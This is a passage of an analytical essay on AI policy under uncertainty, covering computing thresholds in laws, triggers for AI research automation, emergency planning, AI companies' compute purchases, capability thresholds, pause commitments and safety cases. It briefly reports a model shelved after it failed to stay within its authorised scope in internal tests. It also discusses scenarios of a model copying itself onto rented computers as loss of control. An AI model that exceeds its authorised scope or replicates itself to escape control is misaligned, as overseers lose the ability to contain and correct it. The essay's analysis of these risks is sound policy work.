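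Narayanan and Kapoor guard against the first mistake by asking whether a policy would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect real risks and gives industry a respectable reason for delay, and they recommend rules that produce evidence.

An investigation at Anthropic supports their concern. METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is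 Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but if so, public evidence will not simply build up while a government waits, and officials will need a way to see the withheld details in confidence.

Waiting may also be riskier than it used to be. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace continued, the models would improve as much in the two years it took to pass a law as they would have in four years at the old rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, which would change the four years to between 2.6 and six.

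As in the break-even calculations, a rule that imposes a greater burden needs stronger evidence. A licensing system that keeps small companies out of the market needs a much stronger case than a duty to report serious incidents, which imposes little burden, is easy to repeal and produces evidence itself.

### Thresholds, delays and reviews in recent laws

Legislators can't describe next year's dangerous model, so they have used the amount of computing used in training as a proxy for danger. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a "systemic risk". Training computation has recently grown fast enough to cover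 the tenfold difference between these thresholds in only about a year and a half.

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date. It covers more models each year, including some that are no longer remarkable, and it misses a smaller model that gains a dangerous ability through better training methods.

California partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to publish the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous abilities. The law's threshold determines which companies it covers, while the companies' thresholds determine when they must do more. This is closer to RAND's advice on security policy. But Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that published thresholds differ widely between developers and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

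Delayed start dates give companies time to comply and officials time to write standards. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027. The EU was due to apply its duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026, but has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Postponing these duties is less dangerous than postponing rules on a model's abilities. The harm from a biased recruitment tool grows gradually as more employers adopt it, while one person might cause a disaster with a model that could help make a pathogen.

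Legislators can include review clauses because their first threshold may be wrong. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state law's main definitions, though legislators can ignore the recommendation. A yearly review suits a threshold that could be out of date within eighteen months. In the EU, the European Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law.

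### Two triggers, checked

Sarma and colleagues say a government should revise any plan based on slow AI progress if certain triggers occur. Their two examples are AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

Suppose the shortest qualifying project takes two working weeks, or 80 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam collects estimates of the length of tasks that AI can do, and they imply very different gaps between AI's abilities and this trigger. The last column assumes that task length doubles every four months.

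| Basis of the estimate | Task length | Doublings to 80 hours | Time to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal index of abilities | 30–40 hours | 1.0–1.4 | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI's index converted to METR's scale, 80% success | About 9 hours | 3.2 | 13 months |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, 80% success | 16 minutes | 8.2 | 33 months |
| Real tasks at Google, 80% success | 9 minutes | 9.1 | 36 months |

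The two upper estimates are extrapolations from scores on tests, most of which a computer can mark. METR measures its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. The lower estimates come from work inside the two companies, where instructions can be unclear and tools can fail. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this. He also finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's trend. If that is right, the last two times in the table are too short.

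However, Naam's comparison depends on requiring 80% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and 46% of those that would take two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the requirement were 50%, OpenAI's figure would therefore be around two hours, not 16 minutes. RAND's trigger doesn't specify a success rate, so two officials could read the same data and disagree about whether AI had met it.

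The evidence on the second trigger is also incomplete. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI's success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved.

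METR measured speed instead of the share of work automated. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI but is very unsure of that figure. Research would go twice as fast if AI did half of it instantly, or if AI helped people do all of it in half the time. Only the first case would meet RAND's trigger, but METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant.

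AI still does poorly at research that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. On this evidence, AI has probably reached neither trigger, but a government that relied on either would be arguing about definitions within months.

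### Should a trigger be automatic?

The RAND review seems inconsistent about triggers. Its summary recommends concrete triggers tied to things people can observe, but its sixth chapter warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically start a response, because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what it means to cross one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

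The two passages are compatible if a trigger only starts a review, which is all the summary clearly requires. But a review may not lead to any action. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests designed to last for years without any dramatic change in policy. They treat this as a reason to be wary of trip wires, but it could equally be a reason to want them, since governments had not committed to doing anything.

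Anthropic's own threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of its research, shows how such a dispute might go. In the public version of an August 2026 report, the company said that AI had sped up its research greatly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said it had plausibly already exceeded that factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed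 its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around the best estimate is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. The earlier example of a trigger at a 20-hour time horizon has the same problem, because METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 extends well below and well above 20 hours. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has had to guess how long people take more often for the longest tasks.

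A government can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who will judge the evidence and by keeping the automatic step modest. Reaching the trigger might impose temporary testing requirements that lapse unless Parliament renews them, and oblige a minister to publish a decision within sixty days. Ministers would then be unable to ignore the trigger, but the country would not be committed to a drastic measure because of one noisy number.

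### Preparing for job losses

Automatic triggers work better when officials already measure the indicator and can easily reverse the response. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefits begin in a state when its unemployment figures pass a threshold set in law, and end when the figures fall back below it. A government could link wage insurance or retraining grants to unemployment in the same way.

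Tests of AI systems would be a poor substitute for employment figures. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores 12% on their benchmark of difficult work in law, finance, chip design and other fields. Models do far better on many other tests, and none of these scores shows how many people employers will dismiss. RAND's advice to track observed effects therefore makes sense.

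The one large exception to this advice is systems for helping people. Sarma and colleagues warn that these take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government has to build them before it sees the losses. If a new benefit system takes three years to set up and losses peak two years after the first clear sign, a government that starts at that sign will have the system ready a year after the peak. Retraining might not help much either if AI quickly took over a wide range of office work, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

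Decision analysis can settle whether to build a system for paying people who lose their jobs, even though forecasts of job losses are poor. Suppose the system costs $300 million and that, without it, a sudden shock would leave 500,000 people waiting for help, at a cost of $10,000 each. The total harm would be $5 billion, so the system is worth building if the chance of such a shock is above 6%. Decisions about how much to pay, whom to pay and for how long can wait for the evidence.

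### Preparing for an AI emergency

Preparing for the most likely emergency can leave a country unprepared for the one that happens. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to do what defence planners have long done and ask what they must be able to do across many emergencies, without ranking the emergencies by likelihood.

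The researchers built their scenarios from four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm or whether the AI acted without human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one, preferring more severe scenarios when several fit. This guards against focusing too much on one kind of threat, as the American government's planning scenarios did in the 2000s, when twelve of fifteen were about terrorism. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers) out of a possible 32.

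A capability in this method is something a government can do to a particular target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". For each scenario, raters judge whether the capability applies ($A$), whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it ($N$). They then rate its effectiveness ($E$) and its harmful side effects ($X$) from 1 to 3. Two of the rules for choosing capabilities are:

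$$\text{No-regret: } A = 1,\; E \ge 2,\; X \le 2 \qquad\qquad \text{Load-bearing: } N = 1,\; E \ge 2$$

A capability is no-regret if it helps without doing severe damage, and load-bearing if it helps and has no substitute. The table uses invented ratings to apply both definitions to the case of a model that has copied itself onto rented computers.

| Capability | $A$ | $N$ | $E$ | $X$ | No-regret | Load-bearing |
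|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Trace the copies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Shut down an entire cloud provider | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |

Planners then count the share of scenarios in which each capability passes the rule they have chosen.

In the pilot, coordination was often useful but seldom enough to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a system's deployment passed in 32%, the highest share.

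Some emergencies also require many capabilities at once. Loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 that the team rated. If each of those 12 worked 90% of the time, independently, the response would succeed only 28% of the time, and perfecting one of them would raise that to 31%. The raters thought a competent government could improvise much more of the response to a biological attack or cyberattack than to a loss of control.

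The paper's main finding for Britain is a gap in official planning. The national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks expected less than once in 100,000 years. The risk register lists AI as a chronic problem, not as a possible sudden emergency. The 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no named body responsible for working out what an AI crisis would require.

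The team also compared its scenarios with the British government's five futures for 2030 and found that each scenario could happen in at least two of those futures. It concluded that preparing for the scenarios is no-regret under the government's view of the future. That conclusion is too strong, because a scenario that fits two futures may not fit the other three, and few of the scenarios fit the future with the slowest progress.

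The rankings are even less certain. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. They gave every scenario equal weight, so adding more cyberattacks to the library would raise the rank of capabilities that help against them. The "no-regret" label is also too strong, because the rule accepts significant side effects and ignores the cost of keeping a capability ready. The method doesn't show when to invest, so a government would still need forecasts or triggers for that.

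Two of the paper's recommendations don't depend on the rankings. A government can name a lead institution now for each kind of AI crisis, and check whether officials already have working contacts at AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built these contacts only after each emergency had begun.

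## Which methods suit decisions inside AI companies?

An AI company knows more about its own models than any government does, and it can change its plans within days. It also judges its own work, and usually earns more if it decides to go ahead. These conditions affect how it buys computing capacity, how it decides whether to release a model, and what it promises about its future conduct.

### Buying computing capacity

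A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so AI companies have to buy capacity for customers they don't have yet. Anthropic's case is unusually well documented because the company published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often talked about the problem.

Anthropic planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth in 2026, according to a transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. But in the first quarter, revenue and usage grew at a rate that would multiply them by 80 in a year. VentureBeat reports that Amodei blamed this growth for the company's shortage of computing power.

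The plan was closer to actual demand than this suggests. Growing eightyfold in a year means growing about threefold in a quarter, while growing tenfold in a year means growing about 1.8-fold in a quarter. After three months, demand was therefore roughly 1.7 times the top of the planned range. Growth then slowed. Revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which is about 4.6-fold a year.

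Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 (Deccan Herald, *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*) to $81 billion by the end of October (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). Tenfold growth may therefore turn out to be roughly right for the whole year. Anthropic ran short of computing power in the spring because so much of the growth came early.

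Buying enough computing to match the most optimistic revenue forecast could have ruined Anthropic. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that tenfold annual growth would take annualised revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue grew fivefold each year, it would reach only $250 billion, which is $750 billion less than the annual cost of the computing. Amodei said that even revenue of $800 billion would bankrupt a company that had bought that much. Anthropic therefore bought enough for strong growth but not for tenfold growth.

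Amodei also said that some unnamed rivals didn't understand the risks they were taking. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, lists much larger investment plans for 2026, including $200 billion at Amazon and up to $185 billion at Alphabet, Google's parent. Those two companies have other large businesses that could cover the losses from a mistake, so the same purchase would be less dangerous for them.

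### Where the quantile rule fails

The newsvendor rule sets how much to buy by comparing the cost of being one unit short with the cost of having one too many. Both can be estimated from Amodei's simplified figures for the industry, in which $50 billion of computing serves customers who pay $150 billion. Each dollar of computing brings in $3, so a company misses out on $2 of profit for every dollar it is short. It loses $1 for every surplus dollar if the chips sit idle, so it should buy enough to meet demand in 67% of cases. But an AI company can use surplus chips for research. If that research is worth half of what the chips cost, the company loses only 50 cents per surplus dollar and should buy enough to meet demand in 80% of cases.

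The table shows how much growth the company should then buy for, assuming that demand will not shrink and that every doubling within the range is equally likely.

| Growth the company thinks possible | Buy enough for 67% of cases | Buy enough for 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Up to tenfold | 4.6-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Up to eightyfold | 19-fold | 33-fold |

The rule is correct, but nobody had a distribution good enough to use it on. Changing the assumed value of spare chips changes the order by less than a factor of two, but changing the top of the range changes it by a factor of four or five. A planner who used the upper row in January would have run short by April, and one who switched to the lower row in April would have bought for a growth rate that had ended by the autumn.

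The newsvendor rule also assumes that every surplus dollar costs the same, which isn't true for a company that could go bankrupt. If the company has $130 billion in cash and wants to survive a year in which revenue is only $250 billion, it can commit at most $380 billion for that year, less any other costs, even if the rule gives a higher figure. To set this limit, the company has to choose the worst case it wants to survive, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that case is.

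Amodei reasoned similarly when he concluded that Anthropic could support hundreds of billions of dollars in spending but not trillions. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information, lists planned capacity of 5 gigawatts in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. At Amodei's rough estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, 15 gigawatts would cost $150–225 billion a year.

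The method visible here combines a few growth scenarios with a limit on losses. This is close to the method that the three matching schemes all assign to a continuous range of outcomes without dependable probabilities.

### Hedging the purchase

Anthropic tries to buy slightly too little computing capacity and rent the rest at short notice on the spot market, Amodei said in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. This worked in May 2026, when it rented a whole data centre with more than 220,000 chips from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI. It would work less well if demand surged at every AI company at once, because nobody would have much capacity to spare. Anthropic's main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini,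 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that they could put their own needs first.

Anthropic also has to pay for much of its computing capacity even if it doesn't use it, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts make demand more predictable, which may be easier than improving forecasts. In June, however, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases.

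By mid-November Anthropic's own commitments had reached nearly $901 billion, mostly for computing power and chips, with about $71 billion due by the end of September 2027. Amodei replied that the payments are spread over several years and don't look so large compared with the company's cash and revenue. His argument is reasonable for the first year, since revenue is already running at $81 billion a year. The other $830 billion is due in later years, when revenue is much harder to forecast.

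Outsiders can't see what probabilities Anthropic gives to different growth rates, or how easily it could resell capacity it didn't need. Amodei suspects that some rivals have never written down the spreadsheet, but Anthropic hasn't published its own. Its public forecasts may also be lower than its best guesses, which is sensible in business but makes them biased. Before the share sale, Amodei told investors that the company wanted to promise less than it delivered.

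### Thresholds and safety margins

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written framework for deciding when a model needs stronger protection. Each company chooses a few kinds of serious harm, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and defines the levels of ability that would make a model dangerous. These levels divide a continuous range of ability into separate outcomes.

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used two levels of model capability. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A Critical model could open new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

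Because a model could cross a threshold between two rounds of tests, a company needs a lower alert level that leaves some margin. Suppose the dangerous score is $T$, scores rise by $g$ points a month, the company tests every $m$ months, safeguards take $d$ months to prepare, and a test can be wrong by $e$ points. The alert level $A$ should then be

$$A = T - g\,(m+d) - e$$

If the dangerous score is 50%, scores rise by 3 points a month, tests are three months apart, safeguards take two months and the error is 5 points, the company should set its alert level at 30%. At 6 points a month, the alert level falls to 15%. At 10 points a month, it falls below zero, so the company would have to treat every new model as dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns of a similar problem, in which new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate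 them and prepare safeguards.

A safety margin is a forecast of progress over the next few months. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned to test more often or change its alert levels if faster progress made its margin too small. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that includes better training methods as well as more chips. Anthropic also made informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round of testing. If the companies published such forecasts, outsiders could score them within months.

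### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it later said in *Path to Astra*.

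On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and two days later the company began releasing it to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This makes sense if a precaution's drawbacks are small compared with the harm it might prevent, because then even a low probability of that harm justifies it. If OpenAI takes precautions whenever it sees a 10% chance that a model is Critical, it should expect nine out of ten of those models to fall below the threshold. The policy would be reasonable even though it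 would look overcautious.

But the phrase is consistent with either a 5% or a 95% chance. Without a stated probability, outsiders cannot tell whether the September result surprised OpenAI, or check whether its forecasts are well calibrated across several models.

The announcements describe tests against a threshold, followed by a staged release. For harm, the 2013 tree would recommend structured analogy, which the announcements don't mention. The staged release fits the advice to try small steps when uncertainty is high, and it lets OpenAI withdraw access if the safeguards fail. Outsiders can't see how close the test results were to the threshold, who inside the company disagreed, or how much revenue was at stake.

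In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision did not depend on a capability threshold, because those thresholds measure what a model can do and the problem was how this one behaved.

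Good behaviour is hard to establish by testing, because a rare failure matters if people use the model often enough. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with the results, at 95% confidence, is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail in 0.3% of tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would be 3,000 failures. To be similarly confident of no more than one failure a day, the company would need about three million tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble real use. A release decision therefore depends on how widely people will use the model and how bad each failure would be, as well as on the test results.

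Several pauses in 2026 followed security incidents rather than planned tests. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described how the company had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Both companies showed they could stop quickly, but a framework should also make them stop before anything goes wrong.

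### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped this promise in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on roadmaps of planned safety work and on published reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

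Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace. If rivals would cause a share $\rho$ of the prevented harm anyway, the break-even probability must be divided by $1-\rho$. With $\rho$ at 90%, the 2% in the earlier example of a $200 million delay rises to 20%. But if every company makes this calculation, none of them pauses, even if they would all prefer a joint pause. Outsiders also can't check a company's estimate of $\rho$, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to overestimate it.

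The condition about a lead could also be met at the start of a training run but not at the end, since a run can last for months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed commentary on the prospectus, thezvi judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 but then had the best model again.

The original promise rested on the assumptions that Anthropic would recognise when a model had become dangerous, that it could build the safeguards in time, and that a pause would not hand the lead to others. Nobody could know in 2023 whether these assumptions would hold. People who relied on the promise should have treated it partly as a forecast of how Anthropic would behave under pressure, with a probability well below 100%. Anthropic's defenders can say that keeping a promise after its assumptions had failed would be foolish, while critics can answer that the promise only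 mattered when the company would rather not keep it.

Other companies had also said that their safeguards could depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind said its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Under the 2019 scheme, the response to uncertainty this deep is to monitor events and adapt. Anthropic's old policy was closer to an adaptive plan with triggers, because it specified the response in advance. The new one still involves monitoring but leaves more of the response to the company's judgement. A company could keep some flexibility and still be held to its promises if it published the conditions that would release it from a promise, named an outsider to judge whether they had been met, and gave several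 months' notice of any change. Promises about openness are also easier to keep, since a company can publish its test results or give evaluators access regardless of what its rivals do.

In September 2026 Amodei said "We need to slow down" in an interview summarised in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He proposed three steps that month, but Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The others depend on agreement between companies or governments. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar obstacle to measuring how far AI has automated AI research. The companies are best placed to track it, but competition makes each reluctant to be the first to share its figures.

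### Safety cases

Safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy, come from other industries. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. General rules could not cover the dangers of every platform, so each operator had to show the regulator why its platform was safe.

An AI company would start with a claim such as "Releasing this model will not noticeably raise the chance of a major cyberattack". It might support this with three narrower claims: that the model fails at the hardest attacks, that filters block most dangerous requests, and that staff would notice a persistent attacker and cut off access. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can see which one the conclusion depends on most.

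The structure also determines how doubts combine. If the conclusion needs five independent claims to be true and the company is 95% sure of each, it should be only 77% sure of the conclusion. Safeguards that back each other up reduce the overall risk of failure. If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. But if the same trick works on both filters, 10% may still get through, so evidence that the filters fail in different ways can be more useful than a small improvement in either.

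In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind planned to review a safety case before the external launch of any model that had reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A sound safety case would give the company at least part of the causal model it otherwise lacks. The company could then use decision analysis for the parts it understands and analogies only for the rest.

A safety case can also give false assurance. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all fourteen people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which an official review in 2009 found to be full of errors, partly because the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if its staff write the safety case after the launch date has been announced. In offshore oil, a regulator has to accept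 the safety case, while AI companies mostly approve their own.

### Commercial pressure and self-assessment

Anthropic told investors that it must grow revenue rapidly to meet its computing commitments, so those commitments put pressure on its release decisions. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If delaying a model postponed that much growth by a month, it would cost about $0.8 billion in revenue. If the delay prevented half of the same $20 billion loss, the break-even probability would be about 8%, compared with 2% for a delay that cost $200 million.

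A company may include the cost of delay in its calculation. The bias arises when that cost also lowers the company's estimate of the danger, because people who need to launch find reassuring evidence more convincing. Writing down an estimate of the danger before anyone calculates the cost of delay would make this bias easier to detect.

David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while acknowledging that AI's abilities could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes release decisions as judgement calls and does not guarantee that the company will recognise every ability it should restrict.

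Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, so it also has a commercial reason to be careful. This reason is strongest for visible failures that would drive away customers, and weaker for a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. OpenAI gave up an October launch, which must have been costly, and in September it promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

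Anthropic's founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a special share, according to thezvi, so other shareholders who want faster growth can't outvote them to force a release. But the share won't correct the founders' judgement if they are too optimistic about their own models.
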